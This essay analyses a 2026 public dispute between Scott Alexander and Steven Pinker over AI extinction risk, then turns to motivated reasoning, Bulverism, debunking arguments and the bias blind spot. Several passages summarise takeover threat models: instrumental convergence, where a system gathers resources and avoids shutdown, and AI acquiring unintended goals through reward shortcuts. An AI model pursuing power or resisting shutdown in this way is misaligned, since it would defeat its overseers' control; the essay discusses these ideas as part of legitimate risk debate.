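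On September 20, 2026, Alexander wrote on X that Pinker had called people like Alexander paranoid and preposterous often enough, and challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). He called such debates a spectator sport, apologized for any unintended offense, and set out four arguments. Alexander answered with an open letter on October 6. Pinker replied on November 23 in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), which was roughly six times as long as his first letter.

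### Whether intelligence is a single quantity

In the remarks Alexander quotes, Pinker objects to treating intelligence as an amount of power that rises from animals through dull and clever humans to AI, and then to an all-knowing superintelligence. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that it can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting.

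The point about experiments is harder to answer. Suppose a new drug takes two years of thought and one year of trials. A machine that thinks infinitely fast would still need the year of trials, so it would develop the drug only three times as fast as people do. If much of medicine, war and politics depends on facts that nobody has collected yet, a mind far better than Einstein's might accomplish only somewhat more than a good team of experts. In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, Hanania takes a related view, that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, and says his emails with Pinker helped shape it.

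Alexander replies that he doesn't need a theory of intelligence. He says that GPT-6 is smarter than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be smarter than GPT-6, and that at some point the series will pass us. He also cites evidence that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and researchers have found something similar in rats and primates. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found it in AI, where by Alexander's account a single factor explains about 80 percent of the variation in models' scores on a given benchmark. Alexander then recalls a joke paper by Garfinkel and colleagues (2017), which argued that machines can never be larger than humans because size is not one quantity either. A snake, for example, is long but thin. But a cruise ship is bigger than a person even though size has more than one dimension.

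This is a good answer to the claim that no machine could be smarter than people overall, but a weaker one to the claim about experiments. The 80 percent figure describes how existing models differ on existing tests, and those tests don't require anyone to wait a year for a result. Pinker, in turn, overstates what the forecasters have to show when he attacks "perfect omniscience", because a dangerous machine would not have to know everything. Machines could also run many trials at once, which would shorten the search for a drug even if each trial still took a year.

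### Whether a smart machine would want power

In the best-known story of AI catastrophe, an imaginary system told to make paperclips uses up the whole world, people included, as raw material. Pinker calls the story preposterous in his letter. He thinks it confuses intelligence with a desire to dominate, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese summary of a report in The Decoder.

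One can defend Pinker's view by asking where such a desire would come from. Humans want status and territory because those wants helped our ancestors survive and have children. Engineers keep the systems that customers find useful, which is a very different kind of selection. A machine clever enough to outwit everyone on Earth would presumably also understand that a person who asks for paperclips does not want to be turned into them. According to Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical letter to both men, Pinker also points out that the machines need people to make their chips and electricity.

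Some readers of the 2022 exchange thought Pinker had missed the main argument. In the comments on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, one quotes his remark about imagining that a tool will develop an "alpha-male lust for domination". Others say he seems not to know about instrumental convergence, the idea that many different goals give a system the same reasons to gather resources and avoid shutdown. A machine whose only goal is to cure a disease could seek power without any desire to dominate, because money and computers would help it find a cure and being turned off would stop it.

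The readers also mention the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. Pinker partly agrees, since he too denies that being smart gives a system any particular desire. He and his critics disagree about which goals training will produce. Robbins reports Alexander's view that systems can end up with goals their builders never intended, because they generalize wrongly from their training or find shortcuts to their rewards. Alexander also expects people to hand power over to the machines, in which case the machines' need for our electricity would protect us very little.

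Pinker could reply that instrumental convergence describes what would be useful to a machine, and that a machine with many goals, including leaving people in charge, may never pursue those things. Researchers would need experiments, not the history of human evolution, to find out how reliably training can produce such a machine.

### Moods with decimal points

Pinker notes that Alexander has put the probability of human extinction by AI between one in five and one in three, which makes it more likely than Marco Rubio winning the Republican nomination in 2028. He calls such numbers "moods with decimal points", a phrase that Robbins quotes. The criticism has merit, because nobody can check extinction forecasts against a record of past outcomes, as they can with weather forecasts. When a forecaster gives a 30 percent chance of rain on many days, anyone can count how many of those days were wet.

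Alexander defends making the calculation anyway. One good reason to make it is that people have to decide how much to spend on safety whether or not they write down a number. Another is that "preposterous" is also a judgment of probability, so if an estimate of one in five needs a sound basis, an estimate close to zero does too. Questioning only the higher estimate looks like an isolated demand for rigor. Pinker has a partial defense, because he called most of the doomsday *scenarios* preposterous, and a detailed scenario is less probable than a vaguer version of it.

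In the example he quotes from AI 2027, the AI covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, infects almost everyone with a dozen biological weapons, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones after the survivors. Few people would bet on a sequence that detailed. But if there were 200 mutually exclusive ways for AI to kill everyone, and each had one chance in a thousand, the total would be 20 percent. Alexander's number could then be right even if every story was preposterous. To dispute the number, Pinker needs a reason to think that the whole collection is improbable, and his argument about the drive to dominate is an attempt to give one.

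### What Pinker predicted about progress

Alexander charges that at each new GPT level, Pinker seems to have thought it implausible that AI would become more intelligent than it already was. By 2022, Marcus had noticed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 couldn't solve problems such as counting the trophies on a table after someone adds one to the two already there. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making these mistakes, while by his account Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 could solve the trophy problem, so the 2022 guess was clearly wrong. Alexander now also points to an unreleased OpenAI model that, according to the company, has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow.

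The evidence against Pinker from 2023 is weaker. He observed that the models then couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and wrote, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". Alexander presents this as the third time Pinker made the same mistake, but Pinker's sentence does not predict a halt, because something can improve enormously without improving exponentially.

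Whether the sentence was wrong depends on how AI progress is measured. METR found that the length of software tasks AI can complete has doubled repeatedly, which is exponential growth. Alexander also cites the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. According to Epoch AI, the index has risen by about 15 points a year since 2024, which is roughly a straight line. But its points have no natural meaning, so the straight line is only weak evidence for or against exponential progress.

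In such cases, Alexander assumes that each generation will be better than the last, since nobody has a compelling argument for where progress will stop. Laplace's rule of succession, which gave doomsday predictions one chance in a hundred, can be used to estimate rough odds here too. In 2019 there had been one step, from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and it was an improvement, so the chance that the next step would also be an improvement was two in three. After GPT-3 it was three in four. After five improvements it is six in seven, and the chance that GPT-7, GPT-8 and GPT-9 will all be improvements is again two in three. On this crude count, doubting further progress was a modest mistake in 2019 and would be a larger one today. The rule doesn't estimate how big the improvements will be, so it can't be used to predict when the models will surpass us.

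Pinker has conceded part of the charge. IT之家 reports that he admits underestimating how capable language models would become and not foreseeing how recklessly companies would release them. He published this ten days before Alexander's letter, so Alexander's list mostly adds that Pinker made the mistake more than once. The concession also counts against the suspicion that he moved the goalposts, since he gave the models' success some weight. Nor did he say, in the statements quoted, that a machine able to count trophies would make him fear extinction.

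It's hard to tell how much weight Pinker gave it. He now takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and uncontrolled AI agents seriously, but he still thinks people exaggerate the risk of extinction. Because he refuses to put a number on that risk, readers can't tell whether his estimate has risen tenfold since 2022 or stayed the same.

### Being wrong about capability

Someone who was wrong about what AI could do may still be right that it won't kill us. Suppose a skeptic in 2022 gave AI a 10 percent chance of surpassing people in the coming decades, and a 1 percent chance of causing extinction if it did. The chance of extinction this way was then

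0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001, or one in a thousand

If the skeptic admits a huge mistake about capability and raises the first number to 90 percent, the result is only 0.9 percent. To reach Alexander's one in five, the second number would have to be about 22 percent. The figures are invented, and neither man has endorsed them, but they show that little of the remaining disagreement depends on whether AI will keep getting better.

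The two numbers can be connected, however. Pinker argues that intelligence is a set of limited mechanisms, which is a reason to doubt both that machines will surpass us and that they could overpower us if they did. Anyone who trusts this argument less because of GPT-4 and its successors should raise both numbers. But his argument that intelligence is separate from the drive to dominate never depended on language models being weak.

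The models' success slightly supports Pinker's view. Early versions of the paperclip story were easier to believe when computers took every instruction literally, but present systems usually understand what people mean, as Pinker would expect of a clever machine. This is only modest evidence that a more powerful system would be safe, because a system can understand what people want without pursuing it.

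Alexander's success is limited in the same way. He was right in 2022 that scaling would fix the silly mistakes, so his predictions about the next generation of models deserve more trust. But that prediction was about arithmetic and common sense, and it did not test whether he can tell which systems would act against their developers.

### The accusations

Alexander calls Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and says he proposed the debate to get satisfaction rather than to find the truth, since duels are illegal. He was joking about the duel but evidently meant the accusation. Anger like this is almost no evidence of bias, because someone who believes that a famous intellectual is making extinction more likely will be angry with him whether or not the belief came from sound reasoning.

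Alexander's specific complaint, in a post on X that Pinker quotes, was that Pinker's main contributions had been "to say, or to boost other people saying" that people fear AI because they are male, lead unconventional lives or are paranoid. Pinker answered that he had never criticized Alexander or called him names, and that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person. Both statements can be true, because a person can share insults about a group without writing them or naming any of its members. To judge the complaint, a reader would need to see the posts and separate Pinker's own words from other people's.

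Pinker's distinction between ideas and people doesn't fit everything he has written. In the 2023 passage he criticizes an argument, but he also mentions the communities the worried people belong to, which has no bearing on whether the argument is sound. Alexander has been a prominent member of one of those communities for years, so he had some reason to take the passage personally.

Both men also describe each other's predictions loosely. Alexander stretched a doubt about exponential growth into a prediction that progress would stop. In his November reply, Pinker gives Alexander's odds of extinction, says that Alexander has not given dates, and then remarks that 2027, "about six weeks from now", was the most likely year according to AI 2027. A reader could easily take this as the predicted year of human extinction. In the scenario, AI overtakes human researchers in 2027, and the killing comes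 in mid-2030, as the passage at the top of Pinker's article states. He correctly adds that AI 2027's median dates were later than 2027. Neither slip proves intent to mislead, since people often read an opponent quickly and remember the version that is easiest to answer.

### Alexander's changing number

Alexander's estimate has fallen since his 2023 blog post, which gave one in three. In June 2026 he put the probability of extinction at 20 percent, according to IT之家. His odds went from 1:2 to 1:4, as if he had seen evidence twice as probable in a world where humanity survives. AI improved about as much during those years as he had predicted, so the progress alone gave him little reason to raise his estimate, and other evidence could lower it. A forecaster who counts every new model as another reason for fear would have raised the estimate over the same period.

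Robbins, writing in November 2026, gives Alexander's estimate as 25 to 30 percent. If that reflects a real change since June, Alexander must have seen evidence with a likelihood ratio between 1.3 and 1.7. He could just as well have put a different number on the same feeling, as we would expect if Pinker's joke about decimal points is right. Alexander could settle the matter by explaining which evidence led him to each estimate.

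His arguments do imply some tests. If GPT-7 turned out no better than GPT-6, that would count against his assumption that each generation improves on the last. Robbins reports that he sees two acceptable futures, one in which research on controlling AI succeeds and one in which minds smarter than ours are permanently banned. Success in that research should therefore lower his estimate of the danger, but someone would have to ask him what counts as success and how far the estimate would fall.

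AI 2027 deserves the same treatment as Pinker's old remarks. Alexander and his coauthors had to correct errors in the timeline model, and they moved their dates later, then earlier again. 2027 has not begun, so it's too soon to say whether they were better forecasters in 2025 than Pinker was in 2022.

### What an outside reader can infer

A reader with no idea which man understood AI progress better would start at even odds. If the better judge was three times as likely as the other to be right about scaling in 2022, the odds are now 3 to 1 in Alexander's favor. Multiplying by 3 again for 2019 and again for 2023 would be a mistake, because Pinker was expressing much the same opinion each time, which makes the three statements close to one prediction. Alexander also chose which of Pinker's statements to display.

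The evidence that Pinker is defending a conclusion is weaker. He has applied an uneven standard to probabilities, and he likes to begin with the paperclip story, which is one of the easier targets. But he has also admitted an important error, and in November he took on a scenario that Alexander had helped to write. This evidence doesn't establish what Pinker wants to be true, and a reader who started with a 30 percent suspicion that he was defending a conclusion has little reason to move far from that figure. The same is true of Alexander, who misread one of Pinker's statements but lowered his own estimate in years when AI was advancing quickly.

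The letters also make the practical disagreement look larger than it is. Robbins observes that both men consider AI dangerous and want governments to regulate it, not ban it. Pinker favors careful safety engineering with independent oversight, and holding companies liable for harm. Alexander wants more safety research, limits on computing power and international agreements to slow development, and would accept a ban on superhuman minds if the research failed. Whether Pinker's measures are enough depends on how likely a well-tested system is to acquire goals that its makers missed. Pinker could say what he would expect to see by now if that were common, and Alexander could say what he would expect if it were rare.

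## What a critic's bias does and does not tell you about the claim

If someone proved that Pinker had settled on his conclusion before looking for arguments, that would not change how dangerous superintelligence is. But his readers would have a reason to treat his examples as weaker evidence, since he would have picked them to support a view he already held. How much weaker depends on how he picked them. The same is true of Alexander.

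*The Bottom Line*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes two sealed boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Certain signs suggest which one, such as a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds. A "clever arguer" offers to argue for whichever owner pays him more, and the owner of box B wins the bidding. The arguer writes at the bottom of a sheet of paper that box B contains the diamond, then fills the space above with signs that favor box B and leaves out those that favor box A. He would have written the same last line whatever the signs were, so Yudkowsky considers it evidence only of who paid more. A curious person who listed all the signs before writing down a probability of 85 percent would have written a different number if the signs had been different.

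### Three favorable facts out of ten

A listener who can't examine the boxes knows only the signs that the arguer mentions. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky simplifies her problem to a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. Yudkowsky says the chance that the coin favors heads could be almost anything, because it depends on how the speaker chose which flips to report.

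Suppose ten facts bear on a forecast. Each fact has a 60 percent chance of favoring the forecast if the forecast is true and a 40 percent chance if it is false, independently of the others. A listener who at first gives the forecast a 20 percent chance of being true then learns of three facts that favor it.

| How she learned of the three facts | Chance of this if the forecast is true | Chance of this if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Her 20 percent becomes |
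|---|---|---|---|---|
| She drew three of the ten at random, and all three favored it | 21.6 percent | 6.4 percent | 3.4 | 46 percent |
| An advocate shows any three favorable facts he can find | 98.8 percent | 83.3 percent | 1.2 | 23 percent |
| An advocate shows every favorable fact he can find, and finds only three | 4.2 percent | 21.5 percent | 0.2 | 5 percent |

All three listeners have heard the same true statements. The first advocate can find three favorable facts unless fewer than three exist, which happens about 1% of the time if the forecast is true and 17% of the time if it is false, so his success is weak evidence. The second advocate has damaged his own case, because a listener who knows that he shows every favorable fact can infer that the other seven are unfavorable.

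In practice, nobody knows how many facts an advocate had to choose from. If there were a hundred, he could almost always find three favorable ones whether or not the forecast was true, and the ratio would be very close to 1. Someone who writes about AI every week has far more than ten news stories to choose from, so three striking examples of AI succeeding, or of AI failing, should barely affect a reader's estimate of how good AI is overall.

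Even so, an advocate's evidence is rarely worthless. *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* (dkl9, 2023) replies to Yudkowsky that making a convincing argument is hard, and that for many false claims a clever arguer with ordinary resources can't do it. In the example, an advocate with the same motives as before does something much harder by producing seven favorable facts out of ten. He could do so 38 percent of the time if the forecast were true but only 5 percent of the time if it were false, so his evidence has a likelihood ratio of about 7.

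Hearing an advocate from each side can tell a listener little if the advocates don't show all their evidence. Yudkowsky notes that courts rely on this arrangement because one side or the other has a motive to present each piece of evidence. But if a forecaster and a skeptic each show three facts, and either would have stopped at three, the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. The listener has learned only that between three and seven of the ten facts are favorable, which is equally likely whether the claim is true or false. If she gets both to show everything they have, and the forecaster has seven facts and the skeptic has three, the ratio is about 5.

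### Arguments that a listener can check

A critic's motives matter less when readers can check his claim. Anyone can add up the series that titotal found in the AI 2027 model and get 45 months, and the sum would be the same even if he had disliked the forecasters from the start. His motives might, however, affect which parts of the model he examined.

This reply has a limit, because people miss flaws. Nora misses them in 30 of every 100 arguments for false conclusions, and finding no flaw in a single argument gave her a likelihood ratio of 3. Suppose an advocate drafts five independent arguments, tries them on readers just like her, and publishes one in which they find no flaw. He will have something to publish about 83 percent of the time when the conclusion is false and nearly always when it is true, so the ratio falls to 1.2. Selection therefore weakens the evidence the argument gives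 her, even though she checked it herself. This would not happen if she never missed a flaw, as when checking a short sum.

Yudkowsky warned in both essays against misusing his point to dismiss every unwelcome argument as the work of a clever arguer. A person who is annoyed by an argument usually knows the subject already, including the best points on her own side, so she can't assume the arguer is hiding evidence for her side that she has never heard of. She has to deal with the facts he mentioned. Someone who is new to the subject and has heard only one side has much more reason to be careful. Most people who come across a forecast about superintelligence are in that position, at least at first.

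### Why the critics may look worse than they are

titotal, who has spent years criticizing forecasts of AI catastrophe, thinks it is usually a mistake for newcomers to take the other side's bad arguments as a sign that it is wrong. He imagines a school graduate called Emily who reads careful articles about extinction by AI, then meets friendly, well-informed people who work on preventing it. When she searches for critics, she finds insults, jokes and articles that never address the argument. She concludes that the critics are blinded by their politics and chooses a career in AI policy.

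According to titotal, Emily has overlooked what he calls a motivation gap. Someone who thinks AI may well kill everyone has a strong reason to spend years studying the danger and persuading others. Someone who hears the same arguments and is unconvinced usually moves on to other things. The doubters who do write therefore tend to have another motive, such as anger, party politics, money or amusement, and it shows in their work.

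Suppose 100 people believe in the danger and 1,000 doubt it, and one in five people in each group is a careful thinker. Half of the believers write about the subject, whether or not they are careful thinkers. Among the doubters, only 1 in 100 of the careful thinkers writes about it, compared with 1 in 20 of the others.

- The believers produce 50 writers, of whom 10 are careful, or 20 percent.
- The doubters produce 42 writers, of whom 2 are careful, or about 5 percent.

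Among those who wrote, Emily would find the believers four times as likely as the doubters to be careful, although the two groups are equally careful overall. The difference in the writers' average quality reflects who had a reason to write. She would learn more about the danger by finding the two careful doubters.

Taken too far, the explanation could excuse any amount of bad criticism. One reader objected that good work on both sides comes from people who love inquiry, and that paying a hostile columnist wouldn't make him rigorous. The numbers above don't depend on pay making anyone rigorous, because they concern which people choose to write. A harder problem is that we would also expect weak criticism if the critics were wrong and had no good arguments. Weak criticism would be no evidence if it were equally likely whether the critics were right or wrong. It is probably a little more likely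 when they are wrong, so Emily can count it slightly against them.

titotal doesn't claim that the less motivated side is usually right. The people who warned that certain chemicals were destroying the ozone layer cared far more than those who dismissed the problem, and they were correct. He suggests imagining how strong the critics' case would be if they too had a hundred full-time advocates, or paying people to study the question without first asking their opinion. He also wants readers to promote good skeptical work because it is rare, and admits that this would benefit him. The gap has probably narrowed since he wrote. He expected companies to start paying for skepticism if fear of AI led to laws that threatened their profits, and those skeptics would be calm and well funded but would have a different bias.

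### Explaining an error before finding one

C. S. Lewis used the word "Bulverism" for explaining why an opponent is wrong before showing that he is. He named it after an imaginary boy, Ezekiel Bulver, whose father is arguing that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. Bulver's mother answers, "Oh you say that because you are a man," and Bulver concludes that he need never refute anyone again. According to A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) and its readers' comments, Lewis published a short version of his essay on Bulverism in a magazine in 1941 and a longer one in 1944.

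In Lewis's best example, a man does his accounts and concludes that he has a large balance at the bank, and a friend suspects wishful thinking. The friend can't tell whether the man is right by studying his psychology, because a man can wish for a large balance and also have one. He has to check the figures first. The man's wishes don't matter if the figures are right, but if they are wrong, the friend may then ask whether wishful thinking explains the mistake.

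The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim by its origin and ignoring its content. *Evading The Issue* (Carson, 1984) repeats two of Lewis's examples. A follower of Freud says that people who admire Queen Elizabeth I all have a mother complex, and a follower of Marx says that people favor economic freedom because it makes their class richer. Neither addresses the merits of Elizabeth or economic freedom. The habit is hard to avoid. Carson himself goes on to trace Marxist and Freudian ideas to a belief that thoughts have natural causes like everything else, and he has to explain in parentheses why this is permissible.

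In disputes about AI, a Bulverist dismisses someone's doubts about superintelligence by saying he can't bear the thought of it, or dismisses someone's forecast of it by saying he reads too much science fiction. Even if the explanation is true, the forecast may still be right or wrong. Turing's reply to the "heads in the sand" objection comes close to Bulverism, but he also answered eight other objections on their merits.

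Lewis's rule works for the bank balance because the friend can check the accounts. If the man had only told his friend that he was rich, the friend would have to decide how far to trust him, and the man's habit of wishful thinking would be relevant. Readers of arguments about AI are often in the same position. Few can inspect METR's redacted data or judge a claim about how training shapes a system's goals, so they rely on what experts tell them.

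### When the origin of a belief matters

In a debunking argument, a critic starts from a premise about what does or doesn't explain why people hold a belief, and concludes that the belief is unjustified. Korman (2019), in *Debunking arguments*, finds such arguments in debates about morality, mathematics, religion, free will and color.

Knowing the cause of a belief doesn't always count against it. *You just believe that because* (White 2010) gives the example of a man who believes that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that its name is Owen. The memory causes the belief and is also a good reason for it. White contrasts such cases with those in which learning the cause leaves a person with no reason for the belief. For instance, someone wakes from a coma convinced that Smith murdered Jones, then learns that the coma produced the conviction. He should give up the belief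 and conclude that he never had any evidence against Smith.

Most beliefs about AI fall somewhere between Owen's case and the coma case. Suppose Priya works at an AI company and is sure that AI research will be automated by the end of 2027. A simple debunking argument against her belief has three premises.

1. Priya believes this because everyone she works with believes it.
2. She would have picked up the belief from them whether or not it was true.
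3. Nobody should be confident of a belief that she would hold whether or not it was true.
4. So Priya should not be confident that AI research will be automated by the end of 2027.

Each premise can be challenged. Priya's colleagues may have given her reasons along with their opinion, in which case the first premise leaves out part of the cause. The second is false if they formed their opinion by watching their own systems improve, because they would probably have told her something else if the systems had stalled. The third is too strong. A woman who parked her car a minute ago reasonably believes it is still there, even though she would believe the same if a thief had just driven it away.

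In *Irrelevant Influences* (2018), Katia Vavova defends the more careful principle that people should lose confidence in a belief to the extent that they have good *independent* reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the disputed belief or on the arguments for it. This principle changes how we should assess the case against Priya.

1. Her workplace influenced her belief in a way that has nothing to do with whether the belief is true.
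2. Leaving aside her arguments about AI, this gives her good reason to think that she is probably mistaken.
3. Anyone with such a reason should lower her confidence.
4. So Priya should lower hers.

The argument now depends on the second premise. If Priya learns only that she would have been a skeptic had she worked at a bank, she knows that either she or the bankers are wrong, but not which, and the bankers are in the same position. The disagreement should perhaps trouble her, but it would have done so even without considering where she works. She has a much better reason for doubt if people inside other industries usually announced their breakthroughs years too early. That record doesn't depend on her beliefs about AI, and it also shows which way she is likely to be wrong.

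One objection is that it isn't clear how much Priya has to leave aside. If she ignores everything she knows about AI, she has no way to judge whether her colleagues are competent, and if she ignores very little, she can use her own conclusion to prove that she is reliable. Another objection is that the rule should be stricter, and that she should give up any belief she can't defend independently. Vavova rejects the stricter rule because people would have to give up almost everything they believe, since nobody can show that their eyesight or memory is reliable without using eyesight or memory at some point.

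### Demoting a biased witness

People use debunking more often against their opponents than against themselves. *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (Ballantyne, 2015) divides the reasoning into two parts. The Bias Premise is that some thinker is biased about a claim, and the Debunking Conclusion is that we have reason to put less confidence in what that thinker reports about it. Ballantyne thinks the conclusion usually follows easily from the premise, but that it is hard to find a good reason to accept the premise. He examines several ways of finding one.

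Ballantyne uses the term dogmatic dismissal for reasoning that I am right, that my equally informed and intelligent opponent is therefore wrong, and that only bias could explain the error. This is the most tempting way to conclude that an opponent is biased, and it is how Bulver reasoned. It would let anyone reject any opponent, including people who know far more, so nobody using it would ever need to change their mind.

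A better way to show that someone is biased is to point to evidence so strong that only bias could explain why they resist it. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen gives the example of clever people in the Flat Earth Society who have seen photographs of the Earth from space. Ballantyne accepts the example but thinks the method will rarely help, because people seldom have evidence that strong in the disputes they care about. In the dispute about AI, the method works against someone who denies that AI can write a working program, but not against someone who doubts or fears that AI will escape human control.

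Ballantyne's third method applies more widely. He borrows an example from the philosopher David Christensen. You attend a high-school music contest and think that Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man beside you says that Aksel played much better, and then you learn that he is Aksel's father. You can discount his opinion without assuming that you are right about Kirsten. The reasoning has three premises.

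1. Being a performer's father tends to bias a person's judgment of the performance.
2. This man is Aksel's father.
3. You know of nothing about him that would counteract the bias.

The third premise is the easiest to forget. Ballantyne imagines that the father is a professional contest judge who has trained himself not to favor his own students, so he may be as fair as anyone else. Similarly, a METR researcher who needs Anthropic's permission to enter the building has a motive to please the company, but METR may offset some of the bias if it publishes its methods and critics can test them. The AI 2027 team paid critics who found errors in its model. An accuser who lists only the biasing factors leaves out this kind of evidence.

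A biased person can be right, so even a successful debunking of their judgment doesn't show that it is false. Suppose Aksel's father would call his son the better player 98 times in 100 if it were true and 80 times in 100 if it were false. His praise has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, so it should change your view only slightly. It would be evidence against Aksel only if his father were more likely to praise him when he was the worse player.

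The father's bias also makes his opinion unusually informative if he says Kirsten is the better player. He would say so 20 times in 100 if she were and only 2 times in 100 if she weren't, so hearing it multiplies the odds that she is better by 10. Similarly, someone who has decided that a forecaster exaggerates every danger should listen carefully when that forecaster says a danger has shrunk. The same applies when a habitual skeptic becomes worried. A critic who ignores a source because it is biased will miss these reports.

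### The bias blind spot

Some philosophers think they can discount disagreement because they are less biased than their colleagues. Ballantyne quotes Richard Fumerton, who suspects that biases lead some of his colleagues to believe what they want to believe, and who thinks he has more self-knowledge than they do. Fumerton may be right about himself, but nearly everyone can make the same claim, and psychologists have found that many people consider themselves less biased than others.

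Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross (2002), in *The Bias Blind Spot*, reported three surveys in which people rated how susceptible they and others were to various biases. People generally thought they were less biased than the average American, their classmates in a seminar, or other travelers at an airport. In a follow-up study, people who had rated themselves better than average still tended to insist that their ratings were accurate after reading how a bias toward such ratings could have affected them. In another, people explained their test results in self-serving ways and considered those explanations fair, but noticed when someone else did the same.

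Any one of these people could have been correct, since some people are less biased than most. But no more than half of a group can be less biased than its typical member, so many of them must have been wrong. They probably made this mistake because people look for bias in others by watching what they do, but look for it in themselves by examining their own thoughts. People don't notice the steps that Kunda described, such as choosing which memories to search, so a biased person who looks inward will usually find nothing wrong.

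Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich (2012) tested for the blind spot with a range of well-known errors of judgment and found that people with higher cognitive ability had, if anything, a slightly larger one. This may be because clever people have good reason to expect to do better than others on most mental tasks, and expect the same when avoiding these errors, where their advantage is small. People without the blind spot made the errors about as often as everyone else, so admitting to bias is not much of a sign that someone has overcome it.

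Suppose that 95 of every 100 unbiased critics, and 90 of every 100 biased ones, would say they had looked for bias in themselves and found none. A listener who thought there was a 30 percent chance that a critic was biased should lower that to about 29 percent after hearing the critic say this. The critic should find it no more reassuring than the listener does. Ballantyne concludes that people can reasonably debunk their opponents much less often than they would like, and that they need to judge bias in themselves and others by the same methods. Priya could ask the same questions about herself that she would ask about Aksel's father, starting with what she stands to lose if the forecast is wrong.

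### Accusations in both directions

The best-known attempt to explain fear of AI psychologically comes from the computer scientist Andrew Ng. In The Batch (2024), the newsletter of his education company DeepLearning.AI, he asked why some people who know a lot about AI warn of human extinction, and listed five incentives. Big companies can use fear to get governments to burden their competitors, and entrepreneurs can use it to impress investors, since a technology that could destroy the world must be worth a lot. Fear also attracts attention, lets people pose as saviors, and creates customers for businesses that help others comply with new rules. Ng added that people praised for mild warnings tend to make stronger ones, and then feel bound to stay consistent.

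Many readers may have seen the letter in a misleading form. Ng published it on October 30, 2024. On December 21, 2025, a blog about AI in higher education posted a shortened copy, *The Psychology of AI Doom* (2025), without giving the original date. The copy keeps most of the incentives in Ng's accusation but omits his main reservation, a paragraph near the end where he says that the motives behind any specific person's actions are "hard to guess" and that he therefore prefers to argue about what a policy would do. The blogger may only have wanted to shorten the letter.

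Most of the incentives Ng lists apply equally well to him. His company teaches people to use AI, so he has a financial reason to want them unafraid of it. Dismissing extinction risk also attracts attention, and a person who does so can pose as saving open research from foolish lawmakers. Ng had already criticized "sensationalist" claims about extinction in The Batch (2023), so by 2024 he had a position to stay consistent with. None of this shows that he was wrong. If these incentives are equally common on both sides, they give no reason to trust one side over the other. Ng partly addresses the problem by declaring that he strongly favors open source and the AI community, which lets readers take that bias into account.

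The charge that warnings are marketing is stronger, because it can't simply be turned back on the critic. A company can gain from saying that its product is dangerously powerful, and Ng gains nothing similar from saying that it isn't. But the charge applies only to people with something to sell, so it doesn't explain why the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which sells no AI, has been giving the same warning for years. Marketing is a plausible explanation when a company announces a danger while raising money. It is a weaker one, though still possible, when the company gives up revenue or invites stricter regulation by giving the warning. Even a warning that a company issues only to impress investors could be true.

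Ng also accused a prominent supporter of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, of having an undisclosed conflict of interest. That kind of accusation is easier to test than one about wishes, because it depends on whether the person owned a stake in a business and whether they disclosed it. It would be just as fair to make it about an opponent of the bill. The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, the version of the letter on the company's website, still calls the conflict concerning but omits the word "undisclosed". Without that word, the complaint is only that a supporter had an interest, as did many people on both sides.

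Accusations against the skeptics have similar faults. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who expects advanced AI to be extremely dangerous, has sorted AI risk skeptics into types, looked for the causes of their skepticism, compared it with skepticism about other areas of science, and suggested ways to reduce it. Such a classification can be useful, because someone who doubts the forecast dates needs a different answer from someone who thinks AI will be easy to control. But a skeptic could also sort the believers into types, compare them with people who joined doomsday movements, and suggest ways to weaken their belief. Both projects rest on the assumption that the other side is wrong. Yampolskiy, writing with Ambartsoumean, later expressed much the same reservation as Ng.

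Some people also accuse the political left of denying what AI can do because it dislikes the companies that make it. This accusation can pass Lewis's test when the denial concerns a present ability. If a critic says AI can't do a task that anyone can watch it do, he is wrong, and it is then fair to ask whether his dislike of the companies made him slow to notice. It is also fair to ask whether someone believed a demonstration that turned out to be staged because he liked the companies. When the denial is about extinction, nobody has yet shown who is wrong, so there is no error to explain.

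Ng's 2023 letter contains a better way to deal with people one suspects of exaggerating. He sought out people who feared extinction and asked them how it could happen. One answer was that a malicious person could use AI to make a biological weapon. Anyone can examine that answer and Ng's reply without knowing the motives behind them. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) likewise criticizes the reasoning behind AI 2027 and Yudkowsky and Soares's book. El Louadi describes both as asserting that superintelligence will "almost certainly" destroy humanity or make it obsolete within ten years. That fairly describes the book's confidence, though not its dates. Alexander, a coauthor of AI 2027, is far less sure of extinction, but the description may still be partly defensible because making humanity obsolete is a weaker claim than destroying it. Readers can settle that by comparing the description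 with the two works, whatever El Louadi hoped to find in them.

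## Why forecasters and experts disagree about AI risk

In two studies by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which researches how people predict events, AI experts and superforecasters considered the same question and reached very different answers. Motivated reasoning could explain the difference, but so could at least three other factors.

| Explanation | What we should see if it accounts for the gap |
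|---|---|
| Motivated reasoning | People resist good arguments against the answer they want, and the gap follows what each side stands to gain or lose |
| Unequal knowledge | The gap shrinks once people share what they know |
| Different views of how the world changes | The gap survives discussion, and the same people disagree about other dangers too |
| Different readings of the question | The gap shrinks when someone rewords the question or changes the period it covers |

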